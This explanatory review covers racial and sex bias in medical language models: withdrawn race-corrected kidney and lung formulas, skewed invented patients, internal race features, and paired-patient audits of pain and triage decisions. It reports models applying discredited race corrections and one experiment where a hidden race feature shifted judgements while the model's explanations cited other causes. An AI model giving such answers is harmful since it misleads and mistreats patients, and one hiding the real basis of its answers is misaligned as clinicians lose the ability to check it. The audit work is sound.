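A chatbot answering a patient probably doesn't do this calculation. It learns from published prevalence figures and from how often writers connect a disease with a group, so the example shows the direction of the error better than its size. But the old belief that endometriosis is a white woman's disease shaped both the figures and the writing, and neither shows whether Black women have less endometriosis or are just diagnosed less often.

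### Race correction in kidney tests

A race correction is a multiplier or separate reference range that changes a test result according to the patient's recorded race. The kidney multiplier applied to the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), which measures how well the kidneys filter blood. GFR is laborious to measure directly, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. People with more muscle produce more creatinine, so the formulas use age and sex to allow for differences in muscle.

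Two of the most widely used formulas also had a term for Black patients. Hauben (2026), in *What the eGFR race correction teaches us about AI*, traces it to a 1999 study and to an assumption that Black people have more muscle and therefore more creatinine to begin with. The 2009 version appears in Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*. For a man with a creatinine level above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, it is:

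estimated GFR = 141 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.9929^age × 1.159 if Black

For a white man of 50 with a creatinine level of 3.68, the formula gives 18. For a Black man of the same age with the same creatinine level, it gives 18 × 1.159, or 20.9. In the United States, adults can start to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their estimate is 20 or lower, so only the white man qualifies. The Black man would have to wait until his kidneys had declined to the point where the formula gave 17.3 without its race term.

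In 2021 two professional organisations helped develop a formula that doesn't use race, according to Stanford HAI's *The Complexities of Race Adjustment in Health Algorithms*. They objected to using a social category in place of a bodily measurement, and an estimate that is too high can delay the diagnosis and treatment of kidney disease. The new formula's developers removed the race term and refitted the other numbers. Both men in the example now get a result of 19.2, which is higher than the white man's old result and lower than the Black man's, and both now qualify.

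The change does not necessarily lead to different care for patients. *Algorithmic Changes Are Not Enough*, a Stanford study, examined referrals and visits to kidney specialists afterward.

### Race correction in lung tests

In spirometry, the standard lung test, a patient takes a deep breath and blows it out as hard as possible into a machine. The main results are the volumes of air that come out in the first second and in total. Taller people have bigger lungs, so a clinician compares these volumes with those predicted for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Race-specific formulas predicted smaller volumes for Black people. A Black patient with damaged lungs could therefore look closer to normal than a white patient who blew out the same amount of air.

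*What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026) traces the idea behind race correction in lung tests to Samuel Cartwright, a pro-slavery plantation physician who claimed that Black people's lungs had a "deficiency" of 20 percent. Two researchers proposed a correction factor of 1.132 in 1974 after testing asbestos workers. In a 1990 survey, 53 percent of North American laboratories still used no ethnic correction. The main American and European societies for lung medicine began recommending race-specific formulas only in 2005.

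Average lung volumes differ between racial groups in US surveys, even after adjustment for age, sex and height, but the cause is disputed. If polluted air and hazardous jobs cause much of the difference, a formula that treats lower volumes as normal for Black people hides the damage. Several studies also found that people with the same raw lung volume had the same risk of death whatever their race, which a race-specific score obscures. The two societies now recommend a single formula, published in 2022, that averages across four racial groups.

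That formula also contains an assumption about the cause of the gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old formulas predicted 4.0 litres for a white man and 3.4 litres for a Black man of the same age and height. If the new formula predicts 3.77 litres for both, it has moved the Black man's prediction 62 percent of the way towards the white man's. Using it therefore means assuming that 62 percent of the gap is damage and 38 percent is normal variation. Adibi and Sadatsafavi found the same 62 percent when they applied the formulas to US survey data. Their earlier research attributed only about 26 percent of the gap to social conditions.

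The choice also affects employment. In 1978 US regulators required a race-specific factor in lung tests for cotton workers so that employers couldn't use the results to turn away Black applicants. Taking race out makes it easier for Black patients to get a diagnosis, but it can also make it harder for Black applicants to qualify as firefighters.

Some medical societies have kept race in their calculators. The societies whose calculators estimate the risks of chest surgery and of fractures from osteoporosis decided that removing race would reduce accuracy too much and harm underserved patients. To answer these questions correctly, a language model therefore has to follow the current practice for each test rather than always using race or never using it.

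### Withdrawn formulas in model answers

Han and colleagues built on an earlier test of ChatGPT (running GPT-3.5), GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. Between May and August 2023, physicians asked each chatbot the same nine questions five times. All four gave some answers based on discredited ideas about race.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes used race when explaining how to calculate kidney function, although the question hadn't mentioned it, and justified this with the claim about muscle. The chatbots used race in answers about lung capacity only when the question mentioned a Black patient. All four invented or exaggerated racial differences in skin thickness. GPT-4 always answered correctly that Black and white patients have the same pain threshold, but Claude sometimes gave a biological reason for a difference that doesn't exist. None repeated the old falsehood about brain size,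 perhaps because human raters are more likely to recognise it.

A model could give a sound answer to a question on one run and a false one on the next. Five runs are enough to show that a model can make a claim, but too few to measure how often it does. A model that quotes an outdated formula also won't necessarily apply it to a patient.

Han and colleagues tested the second of these. They generated 20,000 imaginary patients with random ages, creatinine levels, sexes and races (Black or white), and asked three models to give each patient's estimated GFR as a single number with no explanation. They then fitted an equation of the same form as the official one to each model's answers. The race term in each fitted equation shows how much the model's estimate changes for a Black patient when everything else is equal. They did the same for lung function, fitting a separate equation for each sex.

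| Model | Kidney factor for Black patients | What an estimate of 18 becomes | First-second lung volume, Black men | First-second lung volume, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.153 | 20.8 | 263 ml lower | 74 ml lower |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 | 22.1 | 439 ml lower | 285 ml lower |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 | 18.1 | 359 ml lower | 162 ml lower |

GPT-4's race factor for kidney function is nearly identical to the 1.159 in the withdrawn 2009 formula. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's is larger, which Han and colleagues read as a possible sign of stronger racial bias, but the model may have been reproducing the older race-corrected formula, which used 1.212. Either way, Claude's estimate could have kept a Black patient off a transplant list for longer than the 2009 formula did.

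Gemini 1.5 Pro applied almost no race correction to kidney estimates but a substantial one to lung estimates, which averaged about 3 litres across the models. A model that gives the current answer on the best-known example of race-based medicine may therefore still give an outdated one elsewhere. Testing only the kidney formula would have missed Gemini's correction for lungs.

Some of the fitted equations also adjust too little for a real difference between the sexes. Women have less muscle on average, so the same raised creatinine level indicates worse kidney function in a woman than in a man. Both official formulas give a woman an estimate about 25 percent lower than that of a man of the same age. Calculated from the coefficients that Han and colleagues report, GPT-4's estimate for her was only about 9 percent lower, Claude's 20 percent lower and Gemini's 25 percent lower. GPT-4 therefore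 overstated women's kidney function relative to men's by about a fifth, which is more than its error for race.

These results are weak evidence about the models people use now. The study came out in April 2026, but it tested versions from 2023 and 2024 that their developers have since replaced. It also made the models answer with only a number, so they couldn't write out the formula, look it up or mention that the guidance has changed. A current model that works through the steps could do much better, but it could also apply the wrong formula more precisely.

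### What newer models do when asked to compare

No one appears to have published a repeat of the kidney and lung tests on models released in 2026. In the closest study, *Same child, different risk*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven chatbots which of two 10-year-olds was more likely to become obese. The children differed in one respect, such as race, sex or family income, and the prompt stated that all other conditions were equal. The questions covered six topics, including diet, sleep and genetic predisposition, and the researchers asked each one three times.

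When a Black child and a white child had the same risk factor, such as a poor diet, six of the seven chatbots rated the Black child at higher risk on most of the six topics. Gemini 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so on all six topics, GLM-4.7 on five, and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Grok 4.1 and Qwen 3.5 Plus on four. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.3 Instant, rated the two children equal every time.

Obesity is more common among Black children than white children in the United States, so a chatbot given no other information about the two children would have some reason to choose the Black child. But the prompt ruled out differences in income, neighbourhood and diet, which probably explain much of the gap. Taken literally, the question was whether being Black raises the risk by itself. The answers on genetics are the most troubling, because every chatbot except ChatGPT rated the Black, Hispanic and Asian children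 at higher risk than the white child, although both children being compared had two obese parents.

ChatGPT's answers are hard to interpret because it may have taken the phrase "all other conditions are equal" literally, or it may avoid any comparison between races. Wang and colleagues also asked general questions about a child's obesity risk, without naming a group, and counted how many answers mentioned that the risk varies between groups. None of ChatGPT's 18 answers did, and the highest rate was Grok's, at 22 percent. Many of these models asserted group differences when asked to make a choice but didn't mention them when answering general questions.

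None of the answers to the general questions contained stigmatising language, so checking for offensive wording would have found nothing wrong. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, and nobody has shown whether the pattern persists in them.

### The patients that models invent

Other researchers, like Xing and Gouliev, ask models to make up patients with a given disease without specifying the patients' race or sex. They then compare these patients with real ones.

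In *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 1,000 patient vignettes for each of 18 diseases. For sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, GPT-4 made the patient Black in 966 of the 1,000 vignettes and a Black woman in 810. Black people and women do have a higher risk of sarcoidosis, but not nearly enough to explain those figures.

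GPT-4 also exaggerated known sex differences in disease. Of the rheumatoid arthritis patients whose sex it stated, 97 percent were women, compared with about 66 percent in reality. For conditions about equally common in men and women, such as COVID-19 and colon cancer, it wrote mostly about men. It generally included too few Hispanic and Asian patients, except in diseases that writers often associate with them. For example, it made too many hepatitis B patients Asian.

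*Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the GPT-4 test on two newer models, OpenAI's o3-mini and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which both write out intermediate reasoning before answering. The researchers generated 36,000 vignettes covering the same 18 diseases and specified that the patients were American. For each disease, they subtracted a group's real share of patients from its share in the vignettes. If 40 percent of real patients and 60 percent of imaginary ones are Black, the difference is +20 percentage points.

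| Group | o3-mini: median difference in points (range) | DeepSeek-R1: median difference in points (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +44 (−12 to +75) | +31 (−21 to +81) |
| White | −8 (−56 to +33) | −21 (−63 to +41) |
| Hispanic | −14 (−27 to +1) | −9 (−26 to +53) |
| Asian | −5 (−37 to 0) | −4 (−35 to +47) |
| Women | −27 (−47 to +31) | −23 (−47 to +33) |

The median overrepresentation of Black patients in GPT-4's vignettes was 15 points. The share of at least one racial group was off by more than 20 points in 12 of the 18 diseases for GPT-4, 14 for o3-mini and 16 for DeepSeek-R1. There is no sign that reasoning helped, but Docking and colleagues took the GPT-4 figures from the earlier paper instead of rerunning the model, so differences in the prompts may account for some of the change.

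The reasoning may have done harm. The researchers read what DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its reasoning for 20 vignettes and found that it justified its choice of patient with phrases such as "more prevalent in", without any figures. The model seems to have turned a fact about relative risk into a rule for choosing the patient's race. Twenty examples are too few to establish that as the cause, and both models date from early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

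### Are these just typical cases?

One objection to these studies is that a model could contain an accurate figure for how common a disease is in each group and still over-represent one group in the cases it writes. A teacher who asks for a case of sarcoidosis usually wants a recognisable one, and a textbook author might also choose a Black woman. A model that writes 1,000 separate cases writes each without access to the others, so if it describes a typical patient every time, nearly all of them will be alike. Docking and colleagues accept that this may be part of the explanation.

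The results for sex fit the objection well. Both reasoning models exaggerated the share of patients from whichever sex a disease affects more often, as they would if they kept choosing the most common kind of patient.

The results for race don't fit it. Black people make up about 14 percent of the US population, so they can have a much higher risk of a disease and still be a minority of those who have it. Even if Black women got fibroids at three times the rate of all other women, they would be only about a third of the patients. Yet *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* found that 99 percent of the fibroid patients invented by Google's Gemma-2 9B were Black. o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 also wrote too many Black patients with high blood pressure, though most Americans who have it are white.

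These models usually underrepresented white people, whereas a model that chose the most common patient would overrepresent them in most diseases. The models seem to have chosen the group most strongly associated with the disease, which is closer to a stereotype than to a typical case.

Two of Zack and colleagues' checks on GPT-4 also bear on the objection. One varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each word. At zero the model always picks the most likely word, so a slight preference for one race would make it choose that race every time. At 1 it picks words in proportion to the probabilities it assigns them. Changing the temperature between these values made little difference, so the skew was already in the probabilities.

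In the other check, the researchers told GPT-4 to consider how common the disease is in each group, which barely changed the results. The model might have lacked accurate figures, or it might equally have had them but been unable to express a proportion in a single patient. Asking for 100 patients in one reply, or for the percentages, would better separate these explanations. When the researchers instead told GPT-4 to avoid bias, it overrepresented women and Black patients for every disease.

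The objection matters less when the vignettes are used to teach students or train other models. If a medical school generates its teaching cases this way, students will see sarcoidosis almost only in Black women and may be slow to suspect it in anyone else, whatever the reason for the skew. Developers who train other medical models on invented patients would pass the skew on to those models. The vignettes are only weak evidence of how a model would answer a patient who asks about her own symptoms. GPT-4 changed some diagnoses when researchers changed only a patient's race or sex, but it wasn't consistently better at identifying a disease in the groups that get it most.

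### Where race and sex sit inside a model

All of these studies infer a model's associations from its answers. Researchers can look for the associations directly in an open model, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect. A model passes each piece of text through a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. If some of these numbers represent a patient's sex, changing them should change the sex of the patient the model describes.

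In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) changed the sex of the patients invented by OLMo-7B-Instruct, a small open model, by editing its activations. Without this intervention, 94 percent of the multiple sclerosis patients it invented were women. The researchers ran the sentence "The patient is Male" through the model and copied the activations for the last word. They then inserted these at the name of the disease while the model was writing about a patient with multiple sclerosis. When they did this at one middle layer, at double strength or more, every patient was male. In the paper's example, Ms. Sarah Johnson became Mr. John Smith, with much the same medical history.

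The activations for the word "prostate", taken from a request for a prostate cancer patient, had the same effect. They also worked outside medicine: in 26 sentences where the model had referred to a nurse, secretary or other worker as "she", inserting the "prostate" activations changed the worker to a man in 25. The model seems to use much the same internal signal for sex whether the cue is a label, a disease or a job. That would help explain how a disease name alone can lead the model to describe a stereotyped patient.

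Race was harder to isolate. Changing one layer had less effect than it did for sex, and changing several neighbouring layers at once worked better but only partly. Ahsan and colleagues conclude that information about race is more spread out, which would make it harder to remove.

*Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network that translates a model's activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Ideally each feature corresponds to a recognisable idea. The researchers ran hospital discharge notes through two versions of Gemma-2 and looked for the feature that best predicted whether the patient was Black or white.

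In the larger version, that feature was stronger for the Black patient in 72 percent of random pairs of one Black and one white patient, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Only 4.3 percent of the notes stated the patient's race, so the model must have been responding mostly to other details. Some were conditions more common among Black patients, such as premature labour, but the feature also responded to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and imprisonment. The researchers found similar associations in gpt-oss-20b, a larger open model from OpenAI.

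To test whether the feature affects the model's judgement, they then gave Gemma-2 summaries of 500 hospital stays and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. Artificially strengthening the feature raised the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the smaller version of the model and 80 points in the larger one. Strengthening the equivalent feature for white patients changed the share by −1 and +9 points. The model's explanations cited factors such as stress or medication and never mentioned race, so a clinician reading them could not have told that race had changed the answer.

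These figures are closer to a maximum than to the effect of an ordinary mention of race, because the researchers strengthened the feature to the level that produced the most "yes" answers without garbling the text. The contrast with the feature for white patients is more informative, since the researchers repeated the experiment with it.

Switching the feature off reduced the share of Black patients among Gemma's imaginary fibroid cases from 99 to 73 percent. Most of the exaggeration remained, so the feature was only one source of it. The experiments also used small models. The strongest commercial models are closed, so outside researchers can't inspect their internals for the same associations.

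## Experiments that change only the patient's race

A model can associate a disease with Black patients and still give Black and white patients the same advice. To test whether race changes the advice, researchers use paired-patient experiments, in which they give a model the same case twice, change only the patient's race, and compare the answers.

Researchers changed very different things in their test cases, which may explain why the published results look contradictory. A large audit of pain treatment found almost no difference by race, while another experiment found that models rated Black emergency patients as slightly more urgent. On a set of exam questions, models were up to 29 percentage points less accurate when the patient was Black. The effects were mostly small where researchers changed only a stated race or a name, and largest in cases that mentioned homelessness or sexuality,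 or that added a misleading life story.

### How the method works

Researchers choose a case in which race should not affect the answer. A broken thigh bone is suitable because anyone who has one needs strong pain relief. Heavy periods are unsuitable because the risk of fibroids differs by race. The researchers then write versions of the case that differ only in the words that indicate the patient's race, such as "Black man" and "white man".

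Suppose researchers give a model 100 cases twice, changing only the patient's race, and ask whether to offer an opioid. If the model's answer changes in 14 cases, the flip rate is 14 percent.

Some of those decisions would have changed anyway, because models pick their words partly at random. To find out how many, the researchers run the white patient's version again unchanged. If 12 of the 100 decisions change, the noise floor is 12 percent.

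It is tempting to subtract 12 from 14 and attribute the remaining 2 points to race. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, show why that can go badly wrong. For a yes-or-no decision on a single case, the expected flip rate is:

average noise floor of the two versions + (difference between the two chances of a "yes")²

Say a model offers an opioid to the white patient in 60 percent of runs and to the Black patient in 50 percent. Two runs for the white patient will disagree 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48 percent of the time, and two runs for the Black patient will disagree 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 50 percent of the time. A run for the white patient and a run for the Black patient will disagree 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 50 percent of the time. This flip rate is only 1 percentage point above the noise floor, the average disagreement between runs for the same patient, although the Black patient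 is 10 points less likely to be offered the drug.

The flip rate can fall below a noise floor measured on only one of the patients. If the model offered the drug to the white patient in 60 percent of runs and to the Black patient in 80 percent, the flip rate would be 44 percent, while the white patient's noise floor would be 48 percent. A flip rate within the noise floor is therefore not evidence that a model is fair.

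The direction of the changes is more informative. If race had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way. In that case, if 14 cases changed, a split at least as uneven as 12 white patients and two Black patients being the one in the pair to get the opioid would occur only about 1.3 percent of the time. A split of seven and seven would be consistent with chance. This comparison, called McNemar's test, needs only one run per patient. It can miss a bias that goes in opposite directions in different cases, such as too little pain relief for kidney stones and too much for fractures.

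Most experiments compare several races on several questions in several models, so some differences will look convincing by chance. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if race had no effect, and researchers usually call a difference statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Among 100 comparisons with no real effect, about five will pass that test. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction sets a stricter limit that depends on how many results have low p-values. With 100 comparisons, a single result passes if its p-value is 0.0005 or less, while ten results all pass if each has a p-value of 0.005 or less.

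Failing to find a difference is also weaker evidence than showing that there isn't one. To show that, researchers choose a margin they consider small enough to ignore, then check whether the whole range of plausible differences fits inside it. If the difference between two patients' pain ratings is between −0.1 and +0.3 points and the margin is 1 point, the ratings are equivalent for practical purposes. But an experiment is inconclusive if the difference in the shares offered an opioid could be anywhere from −15 to +19 percentage points and the margin is 10.

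### How often models disagree with themselves

Bellibatlu and colleagues ran an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 ten times on each of 16 invented cases to measure how much its answers varied when the case stayed the same. The agent worked through each case in steps, rating how urgently the patient needed care, ordering tests, reassessing the patient after the results, prescribing drugs and writing up the visit.

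Two runs of the same case led to different decisions 8.7 percent of the time on average. The figure was 2.2 percent for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9 percent for advising caution with a controlled drug, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, this overall rate, or noise floor, ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 percent. Neither a model's size nor its developer predicted its noise floor, so one model's figure is a poor guide to another's.

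All ten of the agent's runs agreed in 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision, so the noise came from the other 21. A set of easy cases will have a low noise floor with any model.

Researchers often set the temperature to zero to avoid random variation. This removed all disagreement between repeated answers in three of the four models that the team ran on its own computer, but answers from a model on a commercial server still disagreed 2.3 percent of the time. Earlier research traced such variation to small rounding differences that arise when a server processes many requests together. An audit at temperature zero also doesn't test the setting used for patients if the hospital runs its system at a different temperature.

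An early pilot shows how random variation can be mistaken for bias. When the researchers described the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid, 6 of 24 decisions changed, but 5 of 24 also changed when they repeated an identical description. Without that repeat, the first result would have looked like a demographic effect. A wording error affected both figures.

### Undertreated pain in human patients

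Pain is an obvious place to look for racial bias because no blood test or scan measures it, so treatment depends on how a clinician interprets what the patient says and does.

*Trends in opioid prescribing by race/ethnicity for patients seeking care in US emergency departments* (Pletcher and colleagues, 2008) studied visits for pain between 1993 and 2005. Doctors gave an opioid to 31 percent of white patients, 23 percent of Black patients, 24 percent of Hispanic patients and 28 percent of Asian and other patients. *Time to take stock* (Meghani, Byun and Gallagher, 2012) pooled 20 years of US research and found disparities across care settings and types of pain.

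False beliefs about biology may contribute to racial bias in pain treatment. Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations*, surveyed white medical students and residents and found that half endorsed at least one false belief about biological differences between Black and white people. Those who did rated a Black patient's pain lower than a white patient's and made less accurate treatment recommendations.

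A language model could learn the same habits from medical writing, and early ones did. To test for this, Logé and colleagues (2021) wrote *Q-Pain*, a set of vignettes covering cancer pain, other acute and chronic pain, and pain after surgery. GPT-2 and GPT-3 recommended different treatment for different combinations of race and gender. Both models predate the training on human ratings that developers now use. *Racial, ethnic, and sex bias in large language model opioid recommendations for pain management* (Cameron Young and colleagues, 2025) later tested GPT-4 and Gemini on 40 real hospital cases and found that neither race nor sex affected the pain ratings or opioid recommendations.

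### A pain audit of 17 models

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, by Richard Young and Alice Matthews, is a much larger test. In November 2026 they collected 58,080 responses from 24 configurations of 17 models. A configuration is a model with particular settings, such as step-by-step reasoning switched on or off. All 24 configurations answered six cases that the researchers wrote with help from Claude, and 17 of those configurations also answered 50 cases from Q-Pain.

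Each case appeared with eight patients, one man and one woman from each of four groups (white, Black, Hispanic and Asian). One version labeled the patient's race and sex, and the other gave a name instead, although the Q-Pain cases still used "he" or "she". The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and chose a treatment. For the Q-Pain cases, they decided whether to offer an opioid and at which of two doses. Young and Matthews compared each patient with the white man in the same case. They ran each version of a Q-Pain case three times per patient and averaged the differences within each case so that repeated runs didn't count as separate evidence.

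In a pilot on four models, the cases included the patient's own pain score. Two models repeated that score every time, and the other two repeated it in 61 and 83 percent of responses. A model that copies the score isn't assessing pain, so its answers can't reveal bias in how it assesses pain. The researchers therefore replaced the score with descriptions of behaviour, such as pacing or grimacing.

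The study made 1,386 comparisons, 714 on the Q-Pain cases (17 configurations × 2 cues × 7 patients × 3 questions) and 672 on the other six cases. Only 25 had a p-value below 0.05, and none remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study.

Correcting for multiple comparisons separately within each configuration was less strict, because it covered only seven comparisons at a time. Six differences remained statistically significant, and all favoured Black patients. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning on offered an opioid to Black men 10 percentage points more often than to white men. Beam, an open model released in October 2026, rated Black women's pain 0.17 points higher than white men's.

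The results for pain ratings are the strongest. Every difference was within one point, which is half the change that patients with chronic pain typically regard as important. On the Q-Pain cases, 237 of the 238 differences were within a quarter of a point. But a few models barely varied their ratings. In the first part of the study, a small Llama model's rating for each of the six other cases stayed the same across all patients and runs, so its lack of bias there means little.

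One of the two names used for white men accounted for nearly all of an apparent difference between groups in Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. The model seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than white men's. On average, the other patients' ratings were 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker's but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's. A study that used only Greg Baker could have mistaken the effect of one name for an effect of race.

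Changing the patient's race changed answers only slightly more often than running the same prompt again. The median difference was half a percentage point, and the largest was 4.2 points.

### Why the opioid results are less certain

Yes-or-no decisions contain less information than ratings out of ten, so researchers need more cases to measure differences in them precisely. The first part of the audit used four models and six cases, and Young and Matthews couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often patients got a strong opioid.

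In the 50 Q-Pain cases, 229 of the 238 differences in how often models offered an opioid were within 10 percentage points, but only 170 were within 5. For the higher dose, 222 were within 10 points and 118 within 5. The 10-point margin is generous, because a model could stay within it and still have a bias as large as the 8-point gap between Black and white patients in the emergency departments that Pletcher and colleagues studied.

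The decision in the Q-Pain cases is also fairly easy. The expert would offer an opioid at the low dose in all 50 cases, and nine of the 17 configurations offered the white man an opioid at least 95 percent of the time. A bias that changes the decision only in borderline cases would be hard to find here. A better test would include cases where an opioid is doubtful and others where it is wrong.

The models also had to answer in a fixed format, with no conversation or medical record. The three proprietary ones (GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) were small models from 2025, so the audit did not test the leading companies' best models. The researchers did not register their hypotheses before collecting the data.

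### Why models differed more than patients did

The 17 configurations that answered the Q-Pain cases differed widely in how often they recommended the high dose. When the patient was explicitly labeled a white man, the share of high-dose recommendations ranged from 6 percent for Gemma 3 12B to 93 percent for Llama 3.2 3B.

The answers also depended on how a model was run. With reasoning on, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rated pain about a third of a point higher but offered an opioid 9 to 13 percentage points less often. Two copies of Gemma 3 12B, one compressed to run on a local computer and one on a commercial server, differed by about 25 percentage points in how often they recommended the high dose. The copies also differed in software and prompt format, so the compression may not be the cause.

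The most likely explanation is that the cases describe pain clearly but leave the choice of dose to judgement. Each model seems to have developed its own default way of choosing a dose in training, which it applies to every patient. The dose would then depend more on which model is used than on whether the case says "white" or "Black".

A hospital's choice of model could therefore affect a patient's treatment more than the patient's race does. Auditing one configuration also doesn't show whether another is biased. Repeating the audit is cheap, since the researchers paid less than $15 for all the responses from commercial servers.

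A model can treat patients of different races equally and still treat them badly. It would pass a paired-patient experiment if it recommended the high dose to nearly everyone, or if it undertreated every patient.

### Race, income, housing and sexuality in emergency care

In *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (2024), Omar, Soffer and colleagues tested many more characteristics. They gave GPT-4o and eight open models 500 invented emergency cases, first with no personal label and then with each of 23 labels for race, gender, income, housing or sexuality. The models decided how urgent each case was, which tests to order, whether to admit the patient and whether the patient needed a mental health assessment.

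With all nine models combined, calling the patient Black raised the urgency score by less than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is equivalent to fewer than two extra urgent ratings per 100 patients. Some other labels had much larger effects in individual models:

| Label | Decision | Model | Change in average score, compared with no label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Urgency | Llama 3.1 70B | +2.7% |
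| Arab | Mental health assessment | Phi-3.5 mini | −8.2% |
| High income | Amount of testing | Qwen2 72B | +7.4% |
| Homeless | Level of care | Phi-3.5 mini | +13.6% |
| Homeless | Mental health assessment | GPT-4o | +73.3% |
| Bisexual | Mental health assessment | Qwen2 72B | +36.4% |
| Transgender man | Mental health assessment | GPT-4o | +40.6% |

These are some of the most striking results from 828 combinations of model, label and question, so a typical effect is smaller. The 2024 paper describes no correction for that many comparisons, and the table's result for Black patients (p = 0.035) could easily be due to chance. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the effects of homelessness and sexuality on mental health referrals.

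The version published in April 2025, *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, covers 1,000 cases, 31 labels and more than 1.7 million model outputs. It found the same broad pattern, and the main differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A follow-up by the same group found no improvement in GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced.

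The published version included a check for noise. Bellibatlu and colleagues report that Omar's team ran 100 of the cases five times on all nine models and found no significant difference between the repetitions. The averages were therefore stable, but individual answers may not have been. For example, a model could label 20 of 100 patients urgent on every run, but a different 20 each time.

This kind of noise affects the results of Omar and colleagues less than those of a study of flip rates, because they mainly compared averages, in which random changes tend to cancel out. The exception is the overall bias score in the 2024 paper, which ignores whether a difference is positive or negative, so noise alone would give a score above zero.

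Some of the differences may also be reasonable. A homeless patient may have nowhere safe to recover, which is a good reason to consider admission. Being transgender is a much weaker reason to give someone with chest pain a mental health assessment. Race alone is no reason to change the urgency of an otherwise identical case, but these models rated Black patients' cases as slightly more urgent, the opposite of the undertreatment in the human studies of pain.

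Whether a change in urgency does harm depends on how ill the patient turns out to be. In *Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information on large language model emergency triage prioritization*, Jarrett, Yun and colleagues (2026) judged harm by real patients' outcomes. According to Young and Matthews, Jarrett's team found harmful changes in priority when a case mentioned homelessness, substance use, a psychiatric history or frequent visits, or gave a different age, but not when it gave a different race, language or insurance. That matches Omar's finding that housing has a much larger effect than race.

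### Exam questions with a misleading background

The largest reported effects of race come from a data set now called FairMedQA. *AMQA* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the first version, started with 801 questions from the US medical licensing exam. Five models answered them less accurately when the patient was Black than when the patient was white. The gap ranged from 14.9 percentage points for GPT-4.1 to 29.1 for Qwen-Max. In tests of 12 models on a later version, the gaps between demographic groups were 3 to 19 points.

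But the researchers changed far more than race. They told a language model to write a three-sentence background for each patient that would make either the correct answer more likely (a "favorable" background) or a wrong answer more likely (an "unfavorable" one). GPT-4o-mini then tried the question. If the background hadn't had the intended effect, the first model could rewrite it up to twice.

One question describes a man who has ringing in his ears after chemotherapy for bladder cancer. The task is to identify how the drug that caused the ringing works against the cancer. In the favourable version, he is white and heterosexual, lives in an affluent suburb and attends a nationally known cancer centre. In the unfavourable version, he is Black and bisexual, has a low income and sees a rotating team of doctors at a community clinic. His insurance ruled out some standard treatments.

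GPT-4o got the first version right and the second wrong. Race could have caused the error, but so could sexuality, income or the confusing account of his care. The insurance detail is even medically relevant, since it is a reason to doubt that he received the usual drug.

A comparison in the same paper suggests that the background matters more than race. CPV, an older set of questions, changes only one characteristic at a time. The gap between white and Black patients on CPV was 1.1 percentage points for GPT-4 Turbo and 4.2 for GPT-4o, compared with 20.1 and 18.7 on AMQA. The two sets use different questions, which may explain some of the larger gap on AMQA, but probably not most of it.

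The AMQA gaps are unlikely to be noise, because Xiao and colleagues found them highly significant in every model using McNemar's test. They show that misleading social details can distract a model from the medical facts. This is a weakness because patients' notes often contain such details, but the gaps don't measure racial bias. Swapping the backgrounds, so that the Black patient has the favourable one and the white patient the unfavourable one, would show how much of the gap race explains.

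### Names, dialect and earlier conversations

Patients rarely open a message by stating their race, so some researchers use names to signal it. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, put 40 names on otherwise identical job applications, loan applications and emergency cases. They chose their main test before collecting any data, so they couldn't pick the most striking result afterwards. The five models they tested, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are newer than most in the pain audit.

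None of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. When the models rated each emergency patient's priority from 1 to 5, patients with Black names scored 0.003 points higher than those with white names, with a plausible range of −0.015 to +0.021.

The models also ranked four patients at a time, but this test was much less precise and could reliably detect only shifts of about a quarter of a position or more. When the researchers checked it by adding artificial bias to the triage rankings, the analysis measured a shift of 0.50 positions as 0.48 but couldn't clearly distinguish a shift of 0.10 from zero. Across the three settings, being first on the list improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 positions, at least about as much as any effect of race or gender in the study.

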